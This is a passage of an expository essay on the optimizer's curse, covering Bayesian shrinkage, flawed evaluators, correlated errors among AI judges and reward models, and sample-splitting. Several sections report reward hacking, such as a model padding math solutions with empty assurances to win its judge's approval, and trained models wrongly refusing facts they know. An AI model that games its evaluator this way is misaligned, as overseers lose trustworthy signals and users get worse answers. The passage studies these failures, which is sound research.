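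However, the prior and the assumed noise levels both have to be roughly right. If the chooser gives the prior a standard deviation of 100, the noisy estimate of 96 shrinks only to 46, and the chooser still picks the bad action. If the chooser wrongly believes that all ten estimates have noise of 2, shrinkage barely changes them.

### Estimating the prior from data

With many similar options, the chooser can estimate the prior from the estimates themselves, a method called empirical Bayes. The variance of the estimates across options is the prior variance τ² plus the noise variance σ², so if σ² is known, subtracting it leaves τ². With 1,000 options, this works almost as well as knowing the prior. In García Rasines and Young's simulation, the resulting intervals contained the top option's true value 94.9% of the time.

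A result known as Tweedie's formula doesn't even require an assumption about the shape of the prior:

posterior mean = U + σ² × (slope of log f at U),

where f is the density of the estimates across all options. Where high estimates quickly become rarer, the slope is steeply negative and the correction is large. In the running example the slope is −U/2, which gives the familiar factor of one half. *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner's Curse* describes the use of the formula in genetics, where researchers estimate the effects of huge numbers of genetic variants at once.

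Online experiments, in which companies test product changes on random groups of users, roughly meet the assumptions. Their estimates are unbiased by design, and the data provide a good measure of the noise. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues, 2025) compares the estimates from 167 experiments at Meta with the results when the company repeated them on new samples. Normal shrinkage reduced the average error by 12%, and a hybrid method that shrinks outlying estimates less reduced it by 21%. Shrinkage did not improve the 90% intervals, which already contained the second result 92% of the time without correction.

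For a learned evaluator, the noise variance is much harder to estimate. A reward model usually gives the same answer the same score each time, so rescoring the answers would suggest a noise variance of zero and a shrinkage factor of one. Shrinkage would then leave the scores unchanged, however large the model's systematic error.

Tweedie's formula makes a more striking error. Suppose the flaws in the running example, which affect one option in 10,000, give those options scores of 10 plus the usual noise. The density of the estimates then has a small peak at 10, and the formula gives any score near 10 a posterior mean of almost exactly 10. The formula accounts only for noise, so the peak affects its output just as a small group of excellent options would. Collecting more scores would only make the peak clearer.

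### Shrinking a flaw's score

Normal shrinkage reduces the flaw's score from 10 to 5 and the score of the best of 1,000 ordinary options from 4.6 to 2.3, so the flaw's score is still the highest. No correction that depends only on the score and always leaves higher scores higher can change which option ranks first.

| K | Average winning estimate | After shrinking by half | Expected true value |
|---|---|---|---|
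| 100 | 3.6 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| 1,000 | 5.1 | 2.5 | 1.6 |
| 10,000 | 8.3 | 4.2 | −2.2 |

The forecast for a flaw is 5 and its true value is −5, so the remaining average disappointment is ten points times the chance of drawing a flaw. At K = 100 this is only 0.1, which a test could easily miss.

The hybrid correction, which did best at Meta, does worse when the errors are heavy-tailed. In a fuller version of the study, Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026) prove that the correction approaches zero as the estimate grows. With prior and noise variances of one, their formula reduces an estimate of 10 only to 9.6. This design makes sense for product changes, because some really do have unusually large effects. In simulations with very heavy-tailed true effects, normal shrinkage did even worse than no correction. But when the errors are heavy-tailed, the hybrid method leaves estimates inflated by large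 errors almost unchanged.

### Why the right posterior is immune to selection

Halving the scores fails because it assumes normally distributed noise, which is the wrong error model for a flawed evaluator. A defender of Bayesian methods can reply that a posterior computed from the right error model stays correct however hard anyone searches for high scores.

Suppose the chooser sees all the estimates and applies some rule to them. The estimates then determine the choice, so the chosen option's expected true value, given those estimates, is its posterior mean. This holds for every possible set of estimates, so the chosen option's posterior mean is right on average, however many options there are.

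A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* quotes Smith and Winkler's explanation of why this doesn't contradict their theorem. The original estimates are right on average for given true values, while posterior means are right on average for given estimates. Someone making a choice knows the estimates but not the true values.

Shrinking also corrects the estimates when a search follows the score. In the earlier linear example, the error rises twice as steeply as true value, so climbing the score adds one unit of true value for every five units of score. The shrinkage factor is also 1/5, because the error variance is four times the variance of true value. The corrected forecast is therefore right at any distance from the starting point, as long as the linear model holds that far out.

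The posterior must, however, account for all the relevant evidence. García Rasines and Young warn that the immunity fails when an option's true value stays fixed and someone redraws its estimate until the option passes. Mudd and colleagues give the example of a company that tests one change many times and counts only the successful tests. Suppose a judge grades one essay 20 times, with true values and noise as in the running example, and the writer reports only the highest grade. That grade is 1.87 too high on average, and shrinking it by half, as if it were the only grade, still leaves an average overestimate of 0.93. A posterior based on all 20 grades would not have this bias.

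Modeling the flaws solves the running example almost completely. Ordinary options almost never score as high as 10, so such a score is over 100 million times more likely to come from a flaw, and the posterior mean of that option's true value is practically −5. The chooser therefore rejects the flawed option and takes the best ordinary one. At K = 10,000, this raises the expected true value of the choice from −2.2 to 2.7.

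The chooser doesn't need to know exactly how common flaws are. Even if its prior for a flaw were one in a billion, a score of 10 would be over a thousand times more likely to come from a flaw than from an ordinary option. An error model with heavy tails also works, without describing any particular flaw, because it pulls the posterior mean for an option with a very high score back towards the average.

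The table shows how much the posterior mean depends on these assumptions.

| Assumption | Posterior mean for a score of 4 | Posterior mean for a score of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal true values and normal noise | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| Hybrid rule, which allows for heavy-tailed true values | 3.2 | 9.6 |
| Normal true values and heavy-tailed noise (Student's t, three degrees of freedom) | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Normal true values and noise, plus flaws that score 10 | 2.0 | −5.0 |

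Only the last two models would rank the option that scores 10 below the one that scores 4. Ordinary testing may not show which model is right, because a tester whose sample happens to contain no flaw has little reason to prefer the last model to the first.

### What the error model leaves out

Yudkowsky objects that the Bayesian remedy assumes a perfect prior and perfect estimates of the noise. If either is badly wrong somewhere, a search over a wide enough space will tend to find that place.

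In the running example, suppose the chooser now discards every option that scores 10, but the evaluator has a second kind of flaw. It also affects one option in 10,000, and those options score 6 but are worth −5. Ordinary options score above 6 about once in 90,000 draws, so a score of 6 is high but believable. A model that omits the second flaw gives an option scoring 6 a posterior mean of 3. At K = 10,000, the chooser picks an option with this flaw about 57% of the time, and the expected true value of its choice is about −1.6. Once someone discovers the second flaw, the chooser can add it to the model, but there may be a third that produces scores of 5.5.

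Many evaluators also have a maximum score, so their flaws can't be detected by looking for implausibly high scores. An essay judge may give 10 out of 10 to both a brilliant essay and one that exploits the judge's weaknesses. KataGo's value network likewise predicted a win with near certainty in some games that KataGo was about to lose.

In such cases, even the right posterior can't improve the choice if the posterior depends only on the score. Suppose a fifth of a model's answers are correct, and a verifier accepts 95% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones. About 70% of the accepted answers are then correct. A forecast of 70% is accurate on average, but it is the same for every accepted answer, so it doesn't help the chooser pick a correct one.

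Training the model against this verifier can make the 70% figure out of date, because the figure depends on how often the model writes correct answers and how often its wrong answers pass, and training changes both. The immunity argument still holds for a posterior that accounts for these changes, but computing that posterior requires a prior over how the model will change.

Yudkowsky makes a related argument about AI systems that treat their own goals as uncertain. Such a system might act cautiously wherever it is unsure what people want. This works only if its uncertainty is high wherever its estimates are badly wrong, but a strong search will favour options the system is wrongly confident about.

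More data can even remove the protection. If people define the system's goal by a faulty rule, further learning makes the system more certain about what the rule implies without correcting the rule. Similarly, if human raters give essays extra credit for headings, collecting more ratings will make a reward model more certain that headings deserve the extra points.

### Where would the prior come from?

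In *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, Muehlhauser calls the Bayesian solution "rather straightforward", but several commenters on the post had doubts. One could not see which prior to use. Another noted that the corrected estimates still rest on earlier judgements about value and uncertainty, so the correction might only hide old mistakes. A third thought the big problem arises when the set of choices is huge and sparsely explored, as in optimizing a neural network.

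Christian Smith, who was the point person for the main cost-effectiveness analyses at the charity evaluator GiveWell, develops the objection in Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019). A "wrong-way reduction", a term he borrows from the writer David Chapman, replaces a hard problem with a simple method that requires something people usually don't have. The Bayesian remedy requires a record of past estimates alongside accurately measured results.

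Christian Smith grants that the remedy may be excellent for organizations with such a record. Caltrans, with its thousands of completed contracts, would be one. But charities have rarely measured their effects rigorously, and many of the causes donors consider are new. GiveWell's case for treating parasitic worms, for example, relied on follow-ups to a single study with unusual features.

People who lack data sometimes treat all outcomes as equally likely. Christian Smith replies that "a state of ignorance is not a probability distribution". For example, he tries to guess the chance that someone will develop whole-brain emulation, a computer copy of a person's brain, in his lifetime. He first guesses 1 in 10,000, then thinks it might be 1 in 100, and settles on 1 in 1,000 as a compromise.

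Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell, proposed relying on intuition instead, since it may draw on more information than any formula can include. He also held that explicit calculations are rarely reasonable here. Christian Smith finds this odd, because anyone who can describe a prior distribution can do the calculation, however poorly justified the prior is. Smith considers Karnofsky's method sensible critical thinking, but thinks calling it Bayesian makes it sound more rigorous than it is.

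Vague probabilities are sometimes good enough. In the running example, the chooser could underestimate the frequency of flaws by a factor of 100,000 and still make the right choice. But the prior has to include the right kinds of error, and a gut feeling about the evaluator's overall reliability is little help in identifying which answers the evaluator overrates.

Armstrong (2019), in *All I know is Goodhart*, asks how far one very general piece of knowledge can help. Let D = V − U be the difference between true value and proxy for each policy, meaning each course of action. If every possible pattern of differences is as likely as its exact opposite, the differences average to zero, and the best an agent can do is maximize the proxy. But people who know about Goodhart's law expect the policy that maximizes the proxy to be truly worse than some default policy, such as doing nothing. In symbols,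 V(default) > V(top policy), which rearranges to

D(default) − D(top policy) > U(top policy) − U(default).

The right-hand side cannot be negative, because the top policy has the highest proxy score. The inequality therefore rules out more patterns than it leaves, and the remaining ones no longer average to zero. The agent should now maximize the proxy plus the average of the remaining differences, which generally leads to a different policy. Armstrong acknowledges that this alone won't lead the agent to a good policy, and that the agent would need further information.

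A commenter on the post objects that the agent will find a very different policy with a similarly inflated score. For example, suppose the default scores 2, the top policy scores 10 and a third policy scores 9.9, and the prior treats the differences between their scores and true values as independent and equally variable. The inequality then lowers the top policy's expected true value to below 6 and raises the default's to above 6. The third policy's stays at 9.9, so the agent chooses that policy, even though it may have the same fault as the one it replaced. To prevent this, the prior would have to specify which policies are likely to fail together.

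Another commenter points out that knowing about Goodhart's law doesn't tell the agent when to stop increasing the proxy. Suppose true value is x + 2y, the proxy is x alone, and x and y draw on a common resource that limits their sum to 20. Starting from x = 2 and y = 10, raising x to 10 increases the true value from 22 to 30. Raising x further requires lowering y, and at x = 20 the true value has fallen to 20. If the resource had been fully used at the start, any increase in x would have done harm, and if it were unlimited, the agent should never stop. The proxy rises in all three cases, so the agent can't use it to tell which case applies.

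## When does combining several evaluators remove the error?

A prior over an evaluator's mistakes is hard to specify, but comparison with a second evaluator can sometimes reveal them directly. If one evaluator overrates essays with headings and another doesn't, averaging their scores halves the bonus for headings. Averaging doesn't remove errors the evaluators share, so its value depends on how large those shared errors are.

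### The variance of an average

Suppose J evaluators score the same options. Each evaluator's error has standard deviation s, and the errors of any two evaluators on the same option have correlation r. (This is correlation across evaluators, not the correlation across options that weakens the optimizer's curse.) The variance of the sum of their errors consists of J variances, each equal to s², and J(J − 1) covariances, each equal to rs². Dividing by J² gives the variance of the average error:

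[Js² + J(J − 1)rs²]/J² = s²(1/J + r(J − 1)/J).

Suppose each of J evaluators has an error with variance s², and any two errors have correlation r. When r is positive, each error behaves like the sum of a shared part with variance rs² and an individual part with variance (1 − r)s². Averaging the evaluators divides the variance of the individual part by J but leaves the shared part unchanged, so the variance of the average cannot fall below rs², however many evaluators are added. With four evaluators, averaging reduces the variance to 25% of s² if the errors are independent, but only to 55% if r = 0.4.

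Since J independent evaluators would reach a variance of s²/J, a correlated panel is worth

J/(1 + (J − 1)r)

independent evaluators. Survey statisticians use the same formula when people from one neighbourhood tend to give similar answers. The table shows this effective number for several panels.

| Evaluators | r = 0 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.4 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 3.08 | 1.82 | 1.18 |
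| 9 | 9 | 5.00 | 2.14 | 1.22 |
| 16 | 16 | 6.40 | 2.29 | 1.23 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.17 | 2.46 | 1.25 |
| No limit | No limit | 10.00 | 2.50 | 1.25 |

Averaging a hundred evaluators whose errors have a pairwise correlation of r = 0.4 removes less error than averaging four whose errors correlate at r = 0.1. Once a panel has a handful of members, adding one with different weaknesses usually helps more than adding several similar ones.

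### Sixteen evaluators in the running example

Suppose sixteen evaluators replace the single one in the running example, where true values and noise both have a standard deviation of one. If their noise is independent, the chosen option achieves 97% of the true value that perfect selection would give, compared with 71% for a single evaluator. If their noise has a correlation of 0.4, the figure falls to 83%, and adding more evaluators could raise it to at most 85%.

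The flaw, once added, affects one option in 10,000. If all sixteen evaluators score a flawed option 10, their average is also 10. Best-of-10,000 still picks a flawed option 63% of the time, and the expected true value of its choice is −1.8, hardly better than the −2.2 with one evaluator.

If only one evaluator has the flaw, the other fifteen score the option around its true value of −5, and the average is about

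(10 − 15 × 5)/16 ≈ −4.

The option then has practically no chance of winning. Even if each of the sixteen evaluators had its own flaw, best-of-10,000 would still choose an option worth about 3.7 on average, as long as the flaws affected different options. The best ordinary option has an average score of about 4, so roughly ten of the sixteen evaluators would have to share a flaw before the option it affected usually won.

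Averaging protects against a flaw in one evaluator only if the inflated score is not too extreme. If the flawed evaluator gave the option a score of 1,000, the average would be about 58, and the option would win.

### What disagreement measures

When sixteen judges give an answer similar scores, it is tempting to trust the result. Afrin and Shihab show what this agreement can and cannot establish. They measure disagreement as the average squared distance between the judges' scores and the panel's mean score. If the judges have equally large errors and no constant offsets from one another, the expected disagreement is

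s²(1 − r)(J − 1)/J.

Each judge's error variance, s², is the sum of the disagreement among the judges and the variance of their average error. Averaging cancels the first part but leaves the second, which causes no disagreement. For sixteen judges with s = 1 and independent errors, disagreement is 0.94 and the remaining variance is 0.06. If their errors have a correlation of r = 0.9, disagreement is 0.09 and the remaining variance is 0.91. The panel that agrees more therefore has the less accurate average if the individual judges are equally accurate in both cases.

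Judges may also agree because they are all accurate, rather than because they share an error, and it is impossible to tell which from the scores alone. Suppose every judge gives an essay an 8. The essay may be worth 8, or it may be worth 7 and every judge added a point for its headings. Afrin and Shihab prove the general case. Adding any amount to an option's true value and subtracting the same amount from every judge's error on that option leaves all the scores unchanged, and therefore every statistic calculated from them, including disagreement. Estimating shared error thus requires either an outside measurement of quality or an assumption about how the errors arise.

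Discarding answers on which judges disagree removes ambiguous answers and those that exploit a single judge, but it keeps answers that all the judges overrate.

### How search acts on the shared part

Afrin and Shihab bound overestimation in best-of-K in terms of v, the variance of the averaged error. If this error has tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance v, then, ignoring offsets common to all answers, the chosen answer is overestimated by at most √(2v log K) on average. Its true value is lower than that of the best of the K answers by at most twice that amount on average.

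Searching more candidates can cancel the gain from a larger panel. With r = 0.4, an unlimited panel has v = 0.4s², so its limit at K = 100,000 equals that of a single evaluator at K = 100. Adding evaluators therefore lets the search cover at most a thousand times as many candidates under the same limit.

A low correlation between the evaluators' errors is not enough if the condition on the tails fails. In the running example, the shared flaw is so rare that it raises the correlation only to about 0.02, so by the formula the sixteen evaluators are worth twelve independent ones. With the resulting variance, Afrin and Shihab's limit on the average overestimate is 1.3 at K = 10,000, but the actual average is about 9.6. The limit fails because the flaw violates the condition on the tails. A test on 1,000 random options would probably miss the flaw, and the evaluators would then appear fully independent.

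Afrin and Shihab acknowledge that variances and correlations do not determine how the tails behave. They cite a related proof that pairwise correlations between models do not determine how often all the models are wrong at once. The effective number of judges is therefore a good guide to how much ordinary noise a panel removes, but it does not reliably show whether the panel has a rare flaw that a strong search would find.

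### An audit of panels and weighting rules

To test averaging on real judges, Afrin and Shihab had a small language model write 32 answers to each of 320 grade-school math problems. Five judges scored the answers, and an exact check against the answer key determined which were correct. Afrin and Shihab tested all 31 panels that can be formed from the five judges, so that the measured effect of panel size would not depend on which judges they chose.

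Averaging the full panel's scores slightly improved the choices and clearly reduced overestimation. On the 120 problems reserved for the final test, the panel chose correct answers 2.8 percentage points more often than the average single judge (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). It also reduced the average overestimate of the chosen answer by 0.107 on the study's common score scale (interval 0.080 to 0.139).

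Afrin and Shihab also compared the plain mean with more elaborate ways of combining the five judges:

| Rule | Correct choices out of 120 |
|---|---|
| Best single judge | 9 |
| Model of hidden factors that affect several judges | 11 |
| Plain mean | 12 |
| Lowest score | 13 |
| Mean with a penalty for disagreement | 13 |
| Weights based on the judges' error correlations | 13 |
| Perfect selection | 44 |

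No rule for combining scores reliably beat the plain mean, and the best three beat it by one problem. All the rules fell far short of perfect selection, which suggests that the judges' shared errors, or their general inability to recognize correct answers, mattered much more than the choice of rule. The test was difficult, since only 3% of the model's answers were right, and it covered only one kind of task.

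In an earlier audit, Afrin and Shihab found that four reward models from three model families were worth about 1.5 independent ones. This estimate may be too low because they used another reward model's scores as the true quality, and any error in those scores looks like an error that all four models share.

Afrin and Shihab also derived a certificate, an upper limit on overestimation that they can calculate from a sample without assuming that errors are normally distributed. It was valid on the mathematics problems but uninformative, because in every case they tested it allowed errors as large as the score scale permits. With 80 problems, the allowance for sampling uncertainty was about 0.61, while the estimated variance was typically 0.017. Estimating the variance precisely enough would take about 100,000 pairs of answers.

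### Lowest scores and penalties for disagreement

Someone who distrusts the average can combine scores more cautiously. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested two such rules alongside the plain mean. Worst-case scoring takes the lowest score in the panel. The other rule subtracts a penalty for disagreement:

mean score − λ × variance of the scores,

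where λ sets the size of the penalty.

Worst-case scoring and the variance penalty both handle the extreme case in which averaging fails. If one of sixteen evaluators scores a bad option 1,000 and the others score it around −5, the lowest score is below −5, and the variance is so large that even a small λ ranks the option far below the others. Worst-case scoring works as long as at least one evaluator does not overrate the option.

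Neither rule helps when all the evaluators share the flaw. If all sixteen score the flawed option 10, its lowest score is 10 and its penalty is zero. Ordinary options lose points under both rules because the evaluators' independent noise makes their scores differ. The lowest of sixteen scores is on average 1.8 below an option's true value, and with λ = 0.5 the penalty subtracts about half a point. Both rules therefore increase the flawed option's lead over ordinary options. Worst-case scoring also allows a single evaluator that wrongly gives a good option a low score to prevent that option from being chosen.

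Coste and colleagues got encouraging results in 2023 when they followed the design of Gao and colleagues but used panels of five small reward models as the proxies. They also reversed a quarter of the training labels to imitate disagreement among human raters. Under best-of-K with up to 12,500 answers, true quality did not fall with the cautious rules, but it did fall with the plain mean when the labels were noisy. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced the fall, but preventing it entirely also required a small KL penalty.

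The five models in each panel shared a starting model and training data and differed only in their random seeds, so the experiment shows that cautious rules can remove errors that depend on the seed. When Coste and colleagues trained a language model on the plain mean with noisy labels, disagreement within the panel grew to about two and a half times its initial size, compared with a rise of only about 20% with the penalty. The model trained on the mean was apparently exploiting mistakes of individual panel members, which the penalty can detect.

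Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less optimistic conclusion with reward models trained on human preferences. They pretrained five language models from scratch with different seeds, then fine-tuned each into five reward models, again with different seeds. They could then compare panels whose members were pretrained separately with panels whose members shared a pretrained model.

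All the reward models were about equally accurate on ordinary test data, but they often gave their top scores to different answers. Two models with separate pretraining did so more than half the time when scoring the same sixteen answers. In a Reddit summarization task, a larger reward model scored best-of-K summaries above ordinary ones 85.3% of the time when a single model selected them. This rose to 87.3% when the summaries were selected by the mean score of a panel with shared pretraining, and to 90% for a panel with separate pretraining. Using the mean score was usually the best or nearly the best method, and using the lowest score was generally worse.

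Even the more diverse panels did not stop reward hacking. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained an assistant for helpfulness, about half of its answers became lists, compared with roughly 8% of the answers in the preference data. Training a summarization model for quality doubled the length of its summaries, while training for factual accuracy made them shorter and led the model to leave out numbers. Every evaluator in the panel rewarded the same changes, so taking the mean or the lowest score could not prevent them.

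### Why separately trained models make the same mistakes

A new random seed changes a model's starting weights and the order of its training examples, but not the patterns in those examples. If human raters slightly prefer longer summaries, any reward model that predicts their choices well will probably learn to favor length. In Eisenstein and colleagues' data, the preferred summaries were slightly longer than the rejected ones.

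The evaluators in a panel may all extend a pattern from their training data in the same way to summaries much longer than any they have seen. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that panels reflect uncertainty fairly well where the training data leave the answer in doubt, but understate it on inputs far from that data, where a search for high scores tends to lead.

A different architecture doesn't necessarily help if the training data are the same. Eisenstein and colleagues measured quality with a large reward model trained on the same preferences as the panels. They detected more reward hacking when they used a different language model that wasn't trained on those preferences.

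Commercial language models come from different companies, but they are trained on overlapping text and often have similar designs. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often such models make the same mistake. On one set of multiple-choice questions, answered by 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. Random guessing among the three wrong options would give 33%. On a second set, answered by 349 models, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random guessing.

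When two models both got a question wrong, they were more likely to give the same answer if they came from the same company or had the same architecture. More accurate models also agreed more often on such questions, even when they came from different companies. A model from Google and one from the company Writer, which have no publicly known connection, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. Some of the agreement could come from the questions, since one wrong option may be much more tempting than the others, or the answer key may be mistaken. In either case, the models on a panel would share the resulting errors.

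Better models make fewer mistakes, so a panel of them can still be more accurate. But if the models increasingly share the mistakes that remain, each additional model improves the panel less.

### Nine judges worth two votes

Gupta and Joshi cite the estimate in Kohli's *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) that nine AI judges provide only about two independent votes. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Kohli treated the majority verdict of 100 human annotators as the correct answer for each of 1,000 sentence pairs.

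The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so their effective number was

9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.18.

At this correlation, an unlimited panel would be worth about 2.6 votes. Five judges already provided 1.96, so the last four added very little.

The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. According to Kohli's simulation, nine judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94% if they had erred independently. On two further sets of sentences, the best single judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points, but identifying that judge requires knowing the correct answers.

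The nine judges were unanimous on 319 of the 1,000 pairs and were wrong on 9.1% of these. If their errors had been independent, they would have been wrong on about 0.02%.

Choosing judges from different companies did not prevent correlated errors. Each of the three most correlated pairs combined judges from different companies, and the highest correlation, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each family, the effective number of judges fell to 1.93. Asking the judges to reason step by step also lowered it, to 1.94, apparently because their reasoning led them to the same mistakes.

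More sophisticated voting methods barely helped. Weighting the judges by their accuracy, estimated from the correct answers, raised the panel's accuracy from 72.0% to 72.2%. Across four datasets, the best stable method closed 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent voting. A method that used the correlations between judges closed 21% on one dataset but did worse than a simple majority on another.

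Some of the measured correlation may reflect uncertainty about the correct answers. If annotators are nearly evenly split, nine judges who side with the minority all count as wrong, although their view is reasonable. But on pairs where at least 80% of annotators agreed, the effective number was still 2.67. It was also about two on a separate test in which the judges compared two answers to a prompt. Newer judges may give different results, but Kim and colleagues' finding about accurate models gives little reason to expect them to be more independent.

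### Training against a panel

Training gives a model many chances to find an error that the whole panel shares. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter language model on grade-school mathematics without showing it the correct answers. For each solution, they asked an evaluator "Is the answer correct?" and used the log probability of "Yes" as the reward.

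When the model was its own sole evaluator, its accuracy at first rose from about 30% to over 90%, close to what training with an answer key achieved. As training continued, accuracy fell sharply while the reward kept rising. The model had learned to fill its solutions with empty assurances that the answer had to be correct, or to repeat the final answer many times.

Rentschler and Roberts then used the model itself and three fixed models from other developers as a panel of evaluators. The reward became smoother, as expected from the variance formula, but true accuracy still fell late in training. The model again found empty phrases that most of the evaluators approved of.

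The panel's averaging method was already fairly cautious. If three evaluators give "Yes" a probability of 99% and the fourth gives it 1%, a plain average is 74.5%, but averaging the logarithms, as the panel did, corresponds to only 31%. One low score could therefore reduce the reward considerably, yet the panel still failed. In the same study, giving the evaluator the correct answers to just 1% of the problems largely prevented the collapse.

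A panel can also pass on an underestimate that its members share. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, to answer trivia questions or admit that they didn't know. An accepted answer earned 1, a rejected one 0, and "I don't know" 0.5. To discourage guessing, they made the judges so strict that the judges accepted only about 35% of the untrained model's answers.

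The strict judges tended to doubt answers about capitals of states that no longer exist, such as Yugoslavia. Llama correctly named twelve of these capitals in its 750 training questions, and one judge rejected eleven of those answers. After training with that judge, Llama refused to name 98% of the former capitals it had previously answered correctly, on questions not used in training. It still named nearly all the present-day capitals. When Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know", Llama got 94% of the refused capitals right, so training had not erased the information.

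To check that these few verdicts were the cause, Yue and Vance copied another judge's rejections and changed only the verdicts on the twelve answers. Llama refused 31% of the former capitals when all twelve were accepted, 85% when four were rejected, and 97% when all twelve were rejected.

A majority vote of five judges did not fix this, because the judges tended to reject the same correct answers. In a comparison of four of them, 76% to 88% of the correct answers rejected by any one judge were also rejected by at least two of the other three. The five-judge panel was better overall than its members at telling right answers from wrong ones, but at the same strictness it rejected eleven of the twelve former capitals for Qwen and ten for Llama. After training, Qwen refused 85% of the former-capital questions it could answer before, and Llama refused 95%. The usual measures did not detect the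 problem, because the judges mainly changed which questions the models refused, not how many.

Replacing the judges with the model's own votes did much less damage. Before training, Yue and Vance sampled 32 answers to each question and treated an answer as correct if at least 20 samples gave it. Models trained this way refused only 9% to 11% of the former capitals and on average earned almost the same true reward as models trained with an answer key. But samples from one model share its misconceptions. On one set of questions where Qwen was often confidently wrong, the vote rewarded many wrong answers, and the true reward was 3.4 points lower than with the answer key.

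Yue and Vance also tried a single, much stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 5.5. In all six runs, models trained with it never refused a question about a former capital they had known. For these questions, one judge without the blind spot worked better than a vote of five judges that shared it.

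## Does a separate check expose the error, and can it be repaired?

Scoring the winner again exposes a lucky score, because the new noise did not influence the choice. But if the winner in the running example is a flawed option, the same evaluator gives it about 10 again, while an evaluator without the flaw gives it about −5, its true value.

A second check helps only to the extent that its errors have different causes from the first check's. If the error comes from the training data, a useful check must be based on different data or on what happens when someone uses the option.

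### Choosing with one estimate and valuing with another

Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning, estimates the long-run value of each action in each situation. It updates each estimate towards the immediate reward plus the highest estimate in the next situation. In 1993, Sebastian Thrun and Anton Schwartz pointed out that taking the highest of several noisy estimates biases the values upwards. If ten actions are equally good and their estimates have independent noise with a standard deviation of one, the highest estimate exceeds the true value by 1.54 on average.

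The bias also builds up, because each inflated estimate feeds into others. Suppose Q-learning multiplies future value by a discount factor γ, and taking the maximum adds h at every step. A bias of B in the next situation then produces a bias of γ(B + h) in the current one. The bias stops growing when these are equal, which gives

B = γh/(1 − γ).

With γ = 0.9 and h = 1.54, the estimates end up almost 14 too high.

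Hado van Hasselt's double Q-learning (2010) keeps two sets of value estimates and updates them from different experiences. One set picks the action and the other supplies its value. Errors in the second set don't affect the choice, so if its estimates are unbiased, they equal the chosen action's true value on average. That value is lower than the best action's whenever the first set picks the wrong action, so the method underestimates the best action's value by the average regret, which is at least 0.27 for three actions one standard deviation apart.

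The more independent the two sets of estimates are, the more of the upward bias disappears. Suppose their errors on the same action are normal, equally large and have correlation r. An error of 1 in the first set then comes with an average error of r in the second. For the ten equal actions with r = 0.4, the second estimate is still 0.4 × 1.54 ≈ 0.62 too high on average. Two networks that learned from the same data may have more strongly correlated errors than this, and if both learned to give a flawed option a 10, checking one against the other won't expose the error.

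### Split samples that promise the same false gain

Analysts use a similar method, sample splitting, to test decision rules on historical data. They fit one model to part of the data and use it to choose treatments, then fit another model to the rest and use it to predict the results of those treatments.

*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, published in February 2026, examined 55 papers from the journal *Management Science* that reported gains from such rules. In 53 of them, a model predicted the gains, and in 35 of those the same model had also chosen the treatments. Twenty-five of the 53 cited the model's accuracy to defend their results.

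The paper's example of a misspecified model shows how this defence can fail. In medical terms, suppose each patient gets a random dose between 0 and 1. The benefit rises in a straight line to 100 at a dose of 0.99, then drops to zero at 1. A straight line fitted through the origin has a slope of 99.5. Its typical error is only about 6 points, because it is badly wrong only for the top 1% of doses.

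Because the line keeps rising, the analyst recommends a dose of 1 and predicts a benefit of 99.5, but the real benefit is zero. With plenty of data, a second model fitted to the other half of the sample produces the same line, so it also predicts 99.5 and doesn't expose the error.

The paper adds a case in which the model has the right form, since one could object that a straight line was the wrong model. In this case, a refugee's outcome is b times a personal trait x, plus noise, where x is standard normal and the city makes no difference. Nearly all past refugees went to city B, so the data give little evidence about whether x matters everywhere or only in B.

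Ridge regression, which penalizes large coefficients to keep estimates stable, divides the effect evenly between these two explanations. It predicts an outcome of about bx/2 in city A and bx in city B. For a refugee with x = −1, that means −b/2 in A and −b in B, so the model recommends A, although the expected outcome is −b in both. The model predicts an average gain of about 0.20b from sending everyone with a negative x to A, but the true gain is zero.

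This model predicts past outcomes well because so few refugees went to A. A model fitted to separate data would predict nearly the same gain, because the penalty divides the effect in the same way. More data would eventually remove the bias if the share of refugees in A stayed fixed, but in the proof that share shrinks as the sample grows.

### False and real gains in placing refugees

Resettlement agencies in the United States decide where to send refugees who have no ties to a particular place. In 2018, Kirk Bansak and colleagues proposed predicting each refugee's chance of finding work in each city, then choosing the assignment with the highest predicted employment. Published estimates of the improvement from such methods range from 22% to 75%, and all of them originally came from models.

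The February 2026 paper tested this kind of evaluation in a simulation with 43 cities, 33,000 past refugees and 1,000 new ones. Each refugee's chance of a job was the average of a personal component and a city component. Every city was full, so moving one refugee to a better city meant moving another to a worse one, and no assignment could raise average employment. The 2018 method still estimated a gain of about 60%.

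Retraining the models on resampled data did not reliably help. It reduced the false gain for the 2018 method and nearly eliminated it for a second kind of model, but the second kind still had large errors in other versions of the simulation. For a third kind, the predicted gain grew even larger.

Inverse probability weighting evaluates the new method without predictions, using only the refugees whom the agency happened to send where the new method would have sent them. It gives more weight to those whose placement was less likely. If a city received 2% of refugees, each matching refugee there counts fifty times. This estimate has essentially no bias if the past assignments were random, but it discards most of the data. With 43 equally likely cities, only about 23 of 1,000 refugees would match.

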